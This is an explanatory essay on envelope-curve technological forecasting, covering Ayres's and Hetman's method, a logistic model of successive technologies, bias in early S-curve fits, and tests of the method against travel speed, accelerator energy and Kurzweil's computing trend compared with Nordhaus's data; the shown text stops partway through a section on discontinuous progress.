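# Envelope curve forecasting: extrapolating progress across successive technologies

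## What an envelope curve is and how Ayres used it to forecast

Envelope curve forecasting predicts how well people will be able to do something, such as travel fast, turn fuel into work or calculate, without predicting which technology they will use. The forecaster plots the past performance of all the technologies used for that purpose, draws one curve over the top of them and extends it into the future. The method came out of the technological forecasting of the 1960s. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later broadened it, and forecasters of artificial intelligence now argue over the same kind of reasoning.

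Robert Ayres (1932–2023) was an American physicist turned economist. Miller (2019), in *A tribute to Robert U. Ayres for a lifetime of work*, credits him with pioneering work in technological forecasting and industrial ecology. Ayres described the method in a 1968 chapter and a 1969 book, *Technological Forecasting and Long-Range Planning*. The chapter appeared in *Technological forecasting for industry and government* (Bright, 1968) among the revised papers from a May 1967 conference at Lake Placid, New York.

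### The trouble with extending one technology's curve

A single technology tends to improve along an S-curve. Progress is slow while engineers are learning the basics, then fast, then slower and slower as performance nears a limit, or ceiling. Propellers, for example, limit an aircraft's speed because their blades lose efficiency as the tips approach the speed of sound.

In 1940, a forecaster who fitted an S-curve to the speeds of propeller aircraft and extended it would have predicted that aircraft speeds were about to level off. Propeller aircraft did level off, but jet engines then made aircraft faster. A single curve fails in this way whenever the data don't include a successor technology, one that does the same job on a different principle and has a higher performance limit. Forecasters still commonly use single curves. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology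 Forecasting*, reviewed 25 studies of trend extrapolation and found that growth curves had remained popular over the previous decade.

The envelope method avoids this problem by forecasting a functional capability, such as top travel speed or calculations per second per dollar. A functional capability measures how well people can do a task, whatever technology they use. Each technology adds its own S-curve, and the envelope curve touches the tops of these successive curves, tracing the best capability available at each date.

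In *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, a survey that NATO's advisory group for aerospace research published in 1977, Hetman describes a family of overlapping life-cycle curves with the envelope "tangential to and connecting" them. According to Hetman, the method's main advantage is that it avoids the saturation built into any forecast of a single technology. It leaves room for systems that are just emerging and for ones that nobody has invented yet.

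### Drawing and extending the envelope

The forecaster first chooses a function that the technologies perform and a measure of it that means the same thing for every technology on the chart. Power per unit of weight works for both steam engines and gas turbines, but boiler pressure does not. Mistakes in this choice are easy to make and hard to see afterwards. In *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, Tankwa (2026) discusses the related curves that describe how technologies spread, and warns that analysts treat cumulative stocks, annual additions and market shares as interchangeable when they are not.

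The forecaster then collects dated performance figures for each technology and plots them on a semi-log chart, which has a logarithmic vertical axis. Each equal step up this axis multiplies the value by the same factor, so exponential growth appears as a straight line, and the figures for the oldest technologies remain readable beside those for successors a thousand times better.

The forecaster then draws the envelope, a smooth curve tangent to each technology's S-curve in turn. It runs along the top of the S-curves because it is meant to show the best performance available at each time. In many published examples, Hetman reports, the envelope is a straight line on the semi-log plot, which can be extended with a ruler.

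Analysts have to judge how far to extend the curve. For trend extrapolation in general, Hetman advises going no further than the length of the historical series can reasonably support. He also tells analysts to "get behind the trend", which means identifying the main factors that produced it and attaching a warning to the forecast if any of them shows signs of changing.

The last step is to check the extended envelope against physical limits, distinguishing the limits of a particular technology from those of the function it serves. One of Hetman's charts shows the speed of combat aircraft levelling off at orbital velocity, about 17,400 miles an hour. This is a ceiling for aircraft, but the envelope chart for travel speed continues past it to rockets and interplanetary craft. The known limit for travel of any kind is the speed of light, so an extended envelope that crosses it has failed by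 that date at the latest. Forecasters can also make the opposite error of treating a limit on the current technology as a limit on the function, which is the mistake the method was supposed to correct.

### Why the line should go on

Extending the envelope requires a reason to expect its next stretch to resemble the last, which the drawing alone doesn't provide. Hetman states two assumptions: technological development acquires a kind of inertia as it passes through its stages of growth, and change is a continuous process of substitution, in which the newest and most efficient system takes over before the old one has used up its possibilities.

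Ayres put the first assumption in economic terms. In *Turning point*, Ayres (2006) wrote that the strongest argument for continued growth was one he had made himself, that the economy has a great deal of inertia, so the future is more likely to continue past trends than to depart from them. A footnote refers to his earlier defence of envelope curves, though by 2006 he had come to doubt that exponential growth would last. One source of this inertia is the feedback between growth and research. In the foreword to another report by Ayres, Thomas Lee of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria compares innovation and economic growth to the chicken and the egg. Growth gives firms a reason to invest in research, and the results lead to further growth.

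The second assumption is harder to defend on these grounds. Budgets, laboratories and trained engineers persist from decade to decade, so somebody will probably be looking for a successor. But they cannot guarantee that a better physical principle exists, or that anyone will find it before the old technology reaches its ceiling. Tankwa argues that S-curves are empirical regularities and should not be treated as causal mechanisms or universal laws. Hetman similarly objects to the comparison with biological growth, because it wrongly implies that each technology develops according to its own internal law. An envelope is drawn over several S-curves, so the caution applies to it at least as strongly.

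The early evidence was also thin. By 1977 the literature had been repeating the same examples for a decade, and Hetman doubted that the technique had made much progress. Most authors, he said, nevertheless thought envelope curves particularly suitable for technological forecasting, and some hoped to use them to detect coming breakthroughs.

### The arithmetic of succession

A simple model shows what sets the slope of an envelope. Suppose that technology number *i* follows the logistic curve, the standard formula for an S-curve:

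P_i(t) = L_i / (1 + exp(−k(t − t_i)))

Here L_i is the ceiling, t_i is the date at which the technology reaches half its ceiling, and k sets how steeply it rises. Far below its ceiling the technology improves at a rate of k a year. Once it has reached a fraction *p* of the ceiling, the rate has dropped to k(1 − p). (All growth rates in this model are continuously compounded.)

Now let each ceiling be r times the one before, and let the technologies arrive T years apart. Every S-curve is then a copy of its predecessor, moved T years later and multiplied by r. It follows that the best available capability at any date, M(t), obeys

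M(t + T) = r · M(t)

Capability multiplies by r every T years, so its average growth rate is ln(r)/T a year and its doubling time is T · ln(2)/ln(r), neither of which depends on the steepness k.

It returns in one condition, which is that kT must exceed ln(r). The reason is visible on the semi-log plot. A straight envelope rising at ln(r)/T can touch a technology's S-curve only where the technology's own growth has slowed to that same rate, that is, where k(1 − p) = ln(r)/T. If even the technology's fastest rate, k, is no higher than the envelope's, no such point exists. The date at which a successor overtakes leads to the same condition. Setting P_i equal to P_(i+1) gives

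exp(−k(t − t_i)) = (r − 1) / (exp(kT) − r)

and this has a solution only if exp(kT) is greater than r. Otherwise each newcomer is ahead of its predecessor at every date, and there is no succession to draw a curve over.

If a new technology arrives every 15 years with a ceiling ten times higher than the last, the envelope grows at ln(10)/15, or about 0.154 a year, and capability doubles about every 4.5 years. If the gap between arrivals stretches to 30 years with the same tenfold steps, the doubling time becomes about 9 years. The table adds two other combinations.

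| Rise in ceiling (r) | Years between arrivals (T) | Growth rate, ln(r)/T | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 0.154 a year | 4.5 years |
| 10 | 30 | 0.077 a year | 9.0 years |
| 100 | 30 | 0.154 a year | 4.5 years |
| 3 | 15 | 0.073 a year | 9.5 years |

The trend's growth rate depends only on the ratio of ln(r) to T. If breakthroughs become half as frequent but each raises the ceiling a hundredfold instead of tenfold, the trend can continue at the same rate. It slows if breakthroughs become smaller while the interval between them stays the same.

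k controls the size of the ripple around the line but doesn't change the long-run slope. With tenfold steps every 15 years and k at 0.3, a successor overtakes the old technology when the old one is at about 90 percent of its ceiling. The best available capability grows at about 3 percent a year just before the changeover and about 27 percent just after it. At the changeover, capability is roughly 40 percent below the tangent line. With k at 0.2, the successor overtakes when the old technology is at about 53 percent of its ceiling, and capability is then only about 17 percent below the line.

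The two ways of forecasting also differ most at the changeover. Someone who knew the old technology's S-curve perfectly, with k at 0.3, would correctly forecast at that point that the technology could improve by at most another 11 percent, but the envelope rises a hundredfold over the following 30 years.

That hundredfold depends on the next two technologies arriving on time. If the gap is 30 years instead of 15, the old technology reaches 95 percent of its ceiling about ten years after its midpoint, but the successor does not overtake it until nearly 23 years after that midpoint. In the roughly 13 years between, the best available capability hardly improves, and nobody could tell from performance data alone whether the successor was late or never coming.

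Fitting an S-curve to one technology gives that technology's L, k and midpoint, but not r or T for future technologies, however good the data are. Past values of r and T can be read from the whole chart, but five technologies give only four ratios between ceilings and four gaps between arrivals. An envelope forecast assumes that the averages of these few values will hold.

### Why early data hide the ceiling

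Even the past values of r are less certain than they look on a chart, because the most recent technology is usually still far from its ceiling and the forecaster has to estimate that ceiling. In the Oxford doctoral thesis *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) measured how far off such estimates can be.

Long before its midpoint, at date t₀, the logistic curve is almost exactly an exponential, L · exp(−k·t₀) · exp(kt). Early data therefore determine the growth rate k and the product L · exp(−k·t₀), but they hardly separate the ceiling L from the midpoint. With k at 0.3 per year, doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint 2.3 years later leaves the early part of the curve practically unchanged.

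Wagenvoort generated artificial S-curves with a known ceiling, k set to 0.3 and modest random noise, then fitted curves to only the first part of each. Each condition had 10,000 runs, with 50 data points per curve. One fitting method tries different ceilings, transforms the data so that a logistic curve with the right ceiling would become a straight line, and keeps the ceiling that gives the best linear fit. When the data stopped at 5 percent of the true ceiling, this method's median estimate was about 0.4 of the true value, and half of its estimates fell between 0.2 and 0.55. The more familiar method, which fits the curve directly to the raw values, had a better median, about 0.7, but half of its estimates ranged from 0.2 to 20 times the true value. The downward bias lasted until the data covered 30 to 40 percent of the curve. Estimates of k were nearly unbiased throughout.

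The estimated midpoint was also too early, by about three years with the first method. This agrees with the formula, in which a ceiling estimated at 0.4 of its true height corresponds to a midpoint shift of ln(0.4)/0.3, or about minus three years.

These errors carry over into an envelope. Suppose the newest technology has ten times the ceiling of the last one and a midpoint 15 years later. A forecaster who sees only its first 5 percent and makes the median error will estimate a ceiling four times as high and a midpoint 12 years later, and so will calculate a doubling time of about 6 years instead of the true 4.5. The bias therefore makes an envelope that includes a young technology appear to be slowing when it is not.

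Wagenvoort also developed a correction. Since early data determine k and the noise, one can simulate many curves with those values and a known ceiling, measure how far short the fits fall on average, and scale up the original estimate accordingly. In the simulations, this brought the median estimate at the 5 percent stage close to the true ceiling, with half of the estimates between 0.6 and 1.25 times the true value. The correction works only if the noise has the form the method assumes, and it becomes less accurate when the noise is strong. The thesis is about the adoption of technologies, not their performance, and performance records, which often advance in irregular jumps, may not have noise of that form. The confusion between ceiling and midpoint, however, is a property of the logistic curve and will occur whenever someone fits one to early data.

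Studies of other kinds of data support this. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021), which covers COVID-19 forecasts among other cases, found that fitted S-curves typically place the start of the slowdown close to the present and leave what follows very uncertain. *Beyond S-curves* (2022) compared S-curve forecasts of technologies with those of ARIMA, a standard statistical method that projects a series from its own past values. The errors were mostly similar, but the S-curve error was about a hundred times larger for a minority of emerging technologies, the kind that determine where an envelope goes next.

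Better methods narrow the uncertainty but don't remove it. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) uses 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, to estimate what S-curves usually look like, and tests its forecasts on held-back data. Its 90 percent interval for the energy that solar panels will supply in 2050 still runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a sixteenfold range for one technology already in wide use.

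### The envelope's own ceiling

A straight line on a semi-log plot cannot continue forever if the function has a physical limit. Hetman expected the envelope "to become, in its turn, a logistic curve", as progress across the whole succession of technologies slowed the way it had within each one.

In the model, this happens when r shrinks towards 1, when T lengthens, or both. Even a large amount of remaining room can run out in a few steps. If the ceiling of today's best technology is one thousandth of the limit on the function, three more tenfold steps will reach that limit, which takes 45 years at 15 years a step. Some functions have far more room than that, and for others nobody knows the limit.

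A forecaster cannot determine the envelope's upper limit from the envelope alone while it is still straight, because a high, distant limit and a lower, nearer one fit the record equally well. The first 5 percent of an S-curve does not reveal its ceiling for the same reason. To predict when the line will bend, a forecaster has to consider the physics of the function or look for signs that new technologies are arriving at longer intervals, or raising the ceiling by less, than their predecessors did.

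## How the early forecasts turned out, and Ayres's later doubts

Early writers on envelope curves often wrote about the same few subjects, including travel speed, particle accelerators and energy conversion. Half a century has passed, which is long enough to compare their extrapolations with what happened.

### Travel speed

The speed chart that Hetman printed in 1977 runs from 1750 to 2000. Its envelope climbs from trains and cars through piston-engined and jet aircraft to chemical rockets, and passes Earth's escape velocity, about 25,000 miles an hour. Nuclear rockets, interplanetary craft and interstellar craft appear above that speed. Because the chart ends in 2000, it implied that such vehicles would be flying by about then.

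The top speed of human travel followed the envelope curve until 1969. In May of that year the crew of Apollo 10 reached about 24,800 miles an hour on the way back from the Moon, and no crew has flown appreciably faster since. Stephenson's *Rocket* locomotive had reached about 30 miles an hour in 1829, so top speed grew by an average of 4.9 percent a year between the two dates. If that growth had continued, the top speed would be about 380,000 miles an hour by 2026.

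Forecasters could not have foreseen this trend break, a lasting change in the slope of the envelope, by checking the curve against physical limits, because the speed of light is some 27,000 times the speed of Apollo 10. The US government had even tested a possible successor technology, nuclear rocket engines, on the ground before it ended the programme in 1973. Governments had funded the steepest rise in speed in order to reach orbit and the Moon, and afterwards nobody would pay for much higher speeds.

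Speed in ordinary use stopped rising earlier and at a much lower level. Another of Hetman's charts shows transport aircraft following combat aircraft to higher speeds after a delay. This pattern held for a while. Fighters passed Mach 2, twice the speed of sound, in the late 1950s, and Concorde carried passengers at that speed from 1976. But the airlines withdrew Concorde in 2003, and airliners now cruise at about Mach 0.85, roughly as fast as the first long-range jets.

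Ayres (1987), in *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*, explained that turbulence increases sharply near the speed of sound, and the power an aircraft needs rises steeply with it. Concorde, then still in service, burned several times as much fuel per passenger-kilometre as its subsonic rivals and lost money despite premium fares and large subsidies for building the planes. Extending a curve of record speeds therefore does little to predict how fast most travellers will be able to afford to fly.

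### Particle accelerators

Accelerators drive charged particles to high energies so that physicists can study their collisions. The usual record of progress is the Livingston chart, a semi-log plot of beam energy against time. Older machines fire a beam at a stationary target, while colliders fire two beams at each other, which wastes much less of the energy. To put both on one chart, physicists convert a collider's energy into the beam energy that a stationary-target machine would need for an equally energetic collision. For protons this is approximately

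E_beam = E_collision² / (2 × 0.938)

with energies in GeV (billions of electronvolts) and 0.938 GeV as the energy equivalent of a proton's mass. Because of the square, a tenfold rise in collision energy appears on the chart as a hundredfold rise.

Wolfgang Panofsky, director of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, reviewed the chart twice, ten years apart. In *High Energy Physics Horizons*, Panofsky (1973) reported that energy had risen tenfold about every six years since 1930. Whenever physicists had fully exploited one kind of machine, someone had found another way to reach higher energies. Electrostatic generators were followed by cyclotrons, then synchrotrons, and by 1973 storage rings, which keep beams circulating and make them collide. He wrote that the growth "cannot go on forever", but he saw no sign that it would slow as long as funding stayed near its current level.

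These changeovers continued the trend without large upward jumps, as the envelope method assumes. The research group AI Impacts, in *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2020), found no jump in accelerator energy equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. Its test covered only upward jumps, so it would not detect a slowdown.

Panofsky's condition about funding points to an objection that applies to many envelopes. A machine's energy equals its cost multiplied by the energy each dollar buys, so bigger budgets, as well as invention, can keep the curve rising. According to Panofsky, accelerators had gone from the MeV range (millions of electronvolts) to many hundreds of GeV, while the cost of each installation had risen by one or at most two powers of ten. Energy had therefore grown by between five and six powers of ten. Bigger budgets accounted for roughly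 a sixth to a third of that growth on the logarithmic scale, and the rest came from getting more energy per dollar. A forecaster who extends the line assumes that both trends will continue, though budgets have a limit unrelated to physics.

By 1983 the outlook for cost had worsened. In *From Accelerators to Storage Rings to ?*, Panofsky (1983) found that the cost of stationary-target machines and electron-positron storage rings grows with the square of the collision energy. The cost of proton colliders and of linear colliders, which fire two straight beams at each other, grows in direct proportion to the energy. No known design offered the falling cost per unit of energy that had kept the curve affordable.

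In Panofsky's rough example, a laboratory with a 1 TeV (a trillion electronvolts) beam would have cost about $500 million to build from scratch, or $500 per MeV. Enthusiasts were talking of a 20 TeV machine in the desert for $750 million, or about $40 per MeV. At $500 per MeV, it would cost $10 billion.

Panofsky also recalled an example that counted against him. Near the end of the Second World War, the physicist Luis Alvarez had argued that linear accelerators would replace circular ones for protons, because the cost of a cyclotron rose with the cube of its energy. The argument was sound for the machines of the day, but designers of circular accelerators then invented better ways of keeping the beam together. Panofsky concluded that any argument from scaling assumes that nobody makes a new basic invention.

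This time nobody made one soon enough. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, which was designed for 20 TeV beams, after its estimated cost passed $10 billion. Panofsky had also expected CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, to eventually install a proton ring in the tunnel of LEP, its electron-positron collider. The Large Hadron Collider, which now occupies that tunnel, began high-energy collisions in 2010 and reached 13.6 TeV in 2022.

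Fermilab's Tevatron, near Chicago, produced collisions at 1.8 TeV in 1987. Between then and 2022, when collisions reached 13.6 TeV, the energy on the Livingston chart grew 57-fold, or tenfold about every 20 years instead of every six. At the old pace, collisions would have reached about 1,500 TeV by 2022. CERN has proposed a 91-kilometre ring as the next step, but it would not collide protons until the 2070s. Panofsky had said that his pessimism applied to the "generation after next", which is close to where the trend broke.

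The same 1983 paper contains a more explicit forecast that failed. A chart of electron-positron colliders extends their exponential growth to 2.6 TeV in 2000, but LEP reached only 0.209 TeV that year, about a twelfth of the forecast. Panofsky himself had pointed out the weakness, which was that a single technology, the storage ring, had produced all of the growth on the chart. The chart looked like an envelope but extrapolated only that technology. Most of the linear colliders that might have continued the growth were never built.

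### Energy conversion

An engine cannot deliver more work than its fuel can supply, so a curve of efficiency must eventually level off. Koh and Magee (2008), in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, put the efficiency of steam power at under 1 percent in 1700 and about 40 percent in 2000. For engines that turn fuel into motion, they calculated an average improvement of 1.3 percent a year. At that rate, an efficiency of 40 percent in 2000 would pass 100 percent in about 2071. The real limit is below 100 percent, since any heat engine must discard some of its heat.

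Efficiency gains in the United States had already slowed. In *Turning point*, Ayres measured efficiency as the work obtained divided by the most that the fuel could yield under ideal conditions. He separated the data for 1900 to 2000 by type of energy use and found that most of the gains in electricity generation and internal combustion engines came before 1970. He blamed the exhaustion of the easiest options, along with rigid institutions and regulation that protected established monopolies. These figures cover the equipment Americans actually used, whereas the envelope tracks the best machines. The best gas-fired plants, which use their waste heat to drive a steam turbine, now exceed 60 percent efficiency.

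Early users of the method usually charted measures with no ceiling at 100 percent, such as power per unit of weight, Hetman's example for engines. Koh and Magee used several measures of this kind, taking the highest value in each period. Their results show how much the choice of measure affects the forecast.

| Measure | Average growth a year | Did the trend bend? |
|---|---|---|
| Engine power per kilogram | 5.3% | No clear sign |
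| Engine power per litre | 4.6% | No clear sign |
| Engine power per dollar | 6.4% | Very little progress after about 1945 |
| Electricity transmission, power × distance | 13.2% | No clear sign |
| The same, per dollar of construction cost | 4.3% | No clear sign, but the cost data are poor |
| Efficiency, fuel to motion | 1.3% | Must bend before 100 percent |

A forecaster using power per kilogram would have extended a straight line, even though power per dollar had reached a plateau in much the same engines. Koh and Magee suggest that requirements for fuel economy, quietness and clean exhaust added to the cost of engines over this period. The fitted growth rate hides the plateau, because power per dollar has the fastest average growth of the three engine measures despite hardly improving during the last 60 years of the data.

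Power transmission followed the same pattern as the accelerators. Engineers moved more power over longer distances partly by building more expensive lines, and dividing by cost reduces the growth rate by about two-thirds.

Koh and Magee nevertheless drew a favourable conclusion. Of their 14 measures of energy and information technology, only engine power per dollar showed a clear sign of possible saturation. Individual technologies, such as alternating-current transmission, levelled off, but their successors continued the trend. They therefore rejected S-curves as a description of capability in general. Their evidence for steady growth over a century or more is strong, but they treated efficiency, which is nearest to a hard limit, separately from the 14 measures.

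### Early criticism

Donald Schon, who had led a US government task force on technological forecasting, was early to see the problem of choosing what to measure. In *Forecasting and Technological Forecasting*, published in *Daedalus*, Schon (1967) attributed envelope analysis to Buckminster Fuller, Ralph Lenz of the US Air Force and Ayres. Lenz recommended assuming continued exponential growth unless there were persuasive reasons not to. Ayres treated the envelope as a large S-curve that would slow near physical limits. Schon wrote that in both cases the forecast depends on which parameter the analyst chooses and where the curve is expected to level off. If the forecast fails, the analyst can always say that it used the wrong parameter.

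Travel speed shows how easily a forecast can be defended by changing what it measures. The uncrewed Parker Solar Probe reached about 430,000 miles an hour in 2024, slightly above the line from Stephenson's locomotive through Apollo 10. A defender of the speed forecast could claim that the curve had always included vehicles without people aboard. But the probe gained most of its speed by falling towards the Sun, and its speed is measured relative to the Sun, around which the Earth itself moves at 67,000 miles an hour. The forecast is testable only if the analyst fixes the measure before the result is known.

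Schon also doubted technological forecasting in general. He argued that nobody had a theory of the conditions that produce technological change, and that forecasters often treated technology as if it developed independently of markets, companies and governments. He also argued that a past pattern is no evidence that the pattern will continue when the question is whether the future will resemble the past. Public forecasts can also alter what they predict. Warnings in the 1950s of a shortage of scientists and engineers changed graduate enrolment and led to a surplus.

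Koh and Magee answer the last point well. Most of the trends they measured had gone unnoticed until then, so engineers cannot have been working to meet them. Schon himself still wanted planners to forecast, since a decision to invest in research assumes something about the future. He advised them to use forecasts as aids to decisions, and to regard a policy's dependence on accurate long-range forecasts as a weakness.

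Hetman complained that the literature had repeated the same examples for a decade. Schon's illustrations in 1967 were engine thrust-to-weight ratio, maximum transport speed and accelerator energy, and Hetman was still printing charts of speed and engine performance ten years later. Analysts had good reason to publish the histories that produced impressive trend lines, and nobody recorded how many other functions they had tried, so these few cases cannot show how often the method works.

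### Barriers and breakthroughs

In his 1987 report, Ayres offered some of the theory that Schon had found missing. He argued that technology advances through a series of barriers and breakthroughs. A barrier arises from the laws of nature, the properties of materials or the lack of some supporting technology. A breakthrough overcomes the barrier and opens new territory, where the most valuable discoveries come early. Returns to research then fall as the territory is explored, until progress meets the next barrier. This account explains the S-curve without assuming that technology develops on its own.

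Steel was one of his examples. Smelting iron ore requires about 1,100°C, but making steel in quantity requires more than 1,540°C. Raising a furnace from 1,300°C to 1,350°C was therefore worth little, while raising it from 1,500°C to 1,550°C was worth a great deal. Inventors could see the benefit, and several pursued it at about the same time. Henry Bessemer in England and William Kelly in the United States independently found the same solution, which was to blow air through molten iron.

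Ayres used the history of petroleum cracking, which turns heavy oil into petrol, as his example of the decline within a territory. The original process of 1913 cost $92,000 to develop. Its three main successors, introduced between 1922 and 1942, cost about $7 million, $11 million and $15 million, and outperformed the process before them by 22, 35 and 25 percent respectively. Performance did not improve after 1942.

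The model gives a reason to expect successors, since a barrier with a large reward behind it attracts people who want to break it, but it does not predict when they will succeed. Ayres wrote that the exact timing of breakthroughs is very difficult to predict, and the envelope is regular only if they arrive at a fairly steady rate. He also described how badly experts judge the distance to a barrier. Fusion power kept moving further off as physicists discovered new instabilities in the hot gas, whereas the transistor came quickly and cheaply. He remarked in 1987 that nobody was predicting any more when computers would overtake the best chess players, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion ten years later.

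### Ayres in 2006

By 2006 Ayres had turned against the most ambitious use of extrapolation, the assumption that economies will keep growing exponentially. He still considered inertia the best argument for continued growth, but he called perpetual growth "a pious hope for the future, not a law of nature", and looked at what had driven past growth.

Ayres listed seven drivers of economic growth. Specialised labour, international trade, the move of unpaid household and farm work into the paid economy, and saving had largely exhausted their potential in rich countries. Borrowing from the future and using up natural resources could not continue indefinitely. The remaining driver was the efficiency with which economies turn fuel and materials into useful work, along with whatever new technologies might add. Greater efficiency had cut prices, and lower prices had raised demand and investment, which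 cut prices again. Ayres expected this cycle to weaken because efficiency was improving more slowly and energy was no longer getting cheaper.

Ayres was following Hetman's advice to look behind the trend, but his conclusion was too strong. He thought US growth was almost certainly slowing and "could soon cease altogether". Growth did slow, but so far it has not ceased. It resumed after a severe recession in 2008, and by 2025 US output was more than 40 percent above its 2006 level after inflation. That is about 2 percent a year, compared with more than 3 percent in the half-century before 2006.

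Ayres still used extrapolation. He applied the same idea of inertia to his curve of energy efficiency and concluded that, "barring a miracle", its slowdown would continue. His argument did not extend to every forecast of capability. He accepted that the cost of information technology had kept falling, and disputed only that this would be enough to sustain the whole economy. Later in the paper he said that the timing of specific breakthroughs was extremely difficult to forecast, but he also described the technology of 2100, including robotic factories on the Moon and magnetically levitated trains running at 300 to 500 kilometres an hour.

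## Kurzweil's version and the tests of it

While Ayres was coming to doubt that exponential growth would last, Ray Kurzweil was using a similar chart to argue that it would speed up. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plots 49 well-known twentieth-century calculators and computers by how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, after inflation. The machines used five technologies in turn, which *Where will technology lead us?* (Kurzweil, 2002) lists as electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, covers only the last of them.

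Up to this point, Kurzweil's version is an ordinary envelope curve. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he calls the pattern "a cascade of S-curves" (quoted in Fisher and Severini, *Making AI Inevitable*, 2025).

### What Kurzweil added

Ayres had attributed the envelope to inertia and to the rewards for overcoming technical barriers. Kurzweil proposed a more specific cause, that technology speeds up its own development. Engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, so each generation shortens the work on the next.

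The essay includes a small mathematical model of this. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the stock of knowledge about building computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to V. Together these give dW/dt = cW, which is ordinary exponential growth. He then lets total spending on computers grow exponentially too, at rate g, and makes the growth of knowledge proportional to spending times V:

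dW/dt = c · exp(gt) · W

The growth rate is now c · exp(gt), which rises exponentially. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth. (The formula he prints at the end of the derivation has the square of time in its exponent, so it accelerates more slowly than his equations imply.) In this model the acceleration comes entirely from rising budgets, so the growth rate would become constant if spending levelled off.

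He found the same acceleration in his data. The 49 machines did not lie on a straight line on the semi-log plot but on one that curved upward. By his estimate, computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He fitted this curve to the calculations per second, C, that $1,000 buys:

log₁₀ C = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

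Kurzweil's curve has a doubling time of 4.1 years in 1900, 1.2 years in 2000 and about 8 months in 2050. He used it to predict that in about 2023, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate of a human brain's capacity.

That forecast was too high. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, released in October 2022 at $1,599, performs about 83 trillion operations a second in standard 32-bit arithmetic. Per $1,000, the forecast was nearly 400 times the card's performance in that arithmetic and about 50 times its performance in the 8-bit arithmetic that many neural networks can use. Because the curve is so steep, these gaps mean Kurzweil was early by only four to seven years. The fitted curve reaches the card's 32-bit level in about 2016 and its 8-bit level in about 2019.

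Kurzweil also extended the law from computing to all technology, and to biological evolution before it. He estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. (Doubling every ten years gives just under 15,000, but he expected the doubling to quicken.) *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) makes his best-known predictions: by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything a human can, and by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI, an event he calls the Singularity. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps both dates.

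This last extension is the hardest to test. The claims about computing can be checked, but nobody has a unit for a "year of progress" in technology as a whole, and the number of major advances in a century depends on who draws up the list.

### The computing chart against Nordhaus's data

The Yale economist William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, collected data on 253 computing devices. He measured how fast each could carry out standard tasks. One unit of computer power is the speed of a person who, working by hand, adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. Dividing cost by this measure of speed gives the price of computation.

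The tasks had to change as machines improved. Nordhaus used the speed of addition for early calculators, broader formulas for computers after the Second World War, and suites of test programs for recent ones. Linking these measures could introduce drift, so he had a colleague time simple additions and multiplications on a modern PC. The PC was 470 billion times as fast as a person by that direct test and 410 billion times as fast by the linked index.

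Nordhaus found that before the 1940s computing improved by only about 3 percent a year, roughly as fast as productivity in the rest of the economy. The best machines before the war were 10 to 100 times as fast as hand calculation. As late as 1946, in a contest in Tokyo, an abacus champion beat the US Army's best local operator of an electric calculator in four of five events.

The trend then broke, most probably around 1944. The cost of a computation fell by 37 percent a year from 1945 to 1980 and by 64 percent a year after that. These are continuously compounded rates, so computing power per dollar doubled every 1.9 years in the first period and every 1.1 years in the second, compared with every 23 years at the pre-war rate.

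The table sets Nordhaus's estimates for shorter periods beside the growth rate of Kurzweil's fitted curve at the middle of each period.

| Period | Fall in cost a year, Nordhaus | Growth a year, Kurzweil's curve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 22% (in 1920) |
| 1945–55 | 45% | 31% |
| 1955–65 | 43% | 35% |
| 1965–75 | 36% | 40% |
| 1975–85 | 22% | 45% |
| 1985–95 | 74% | 51% |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 58% |

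Nordhaus's results support part of Kurzweil's argument. Rapid progress began well before integrated circuits, and computing improved faster late in the twentieth century than early in it. But the growth rate jumped in the 1940s, declined for three decades and jumped again in the 1980s, rather than climbing steadily. A smooth curve passes near the data points but does not show these changes. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown.

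The two accounts differ most before 1950. Doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950 gives a 10,000-fold improvement, whereas growth of 3 percent a year until 1944 and 45 percent a year afterwards gives about a 40-fold one. The early data are poor, because Nordhaus had only 32 devices from before 1940 and considered the price and performance figures reasonably reliable for only 12 of them. But he says early estimates disagree by up to a factor of three, which is far too little to explain the difference between the two accounts. The main chart of computing in Kurzweil's 2024 book starts in 1939, so it omits nearly all of the slow period.

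The break of the 1940s is also a problem for Ayres's original method, because electronics was a successor technology that did not continue the earlier trend. A forecaster in 1945 who extended the pre-war trend for 30 years would have predicted about a 2.5-fold improvement in computing per dollar. By Nordhaus's figures, the actual improvement was about 240,000-fold.

### Do successors arrive on the trend line?

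Computing might have been unusual. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends from about 21 areas of technology. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, a new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress. Subtracting the five years that passed gives a jump of 95 years.

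The study counted jumps of at least ten years, and called those of at least a hundred years large. It found 88 jumps, 39 of them large, in 20 of the 38 trends. Many of these came from data too sparse or erratic to show a clear trend. Excluding those left 14 large jumps in 12 trends, caused by ten events. Grace (2020), the first of the study's main authors, adds five events that caused clear jumps of between ten and a hundred years.

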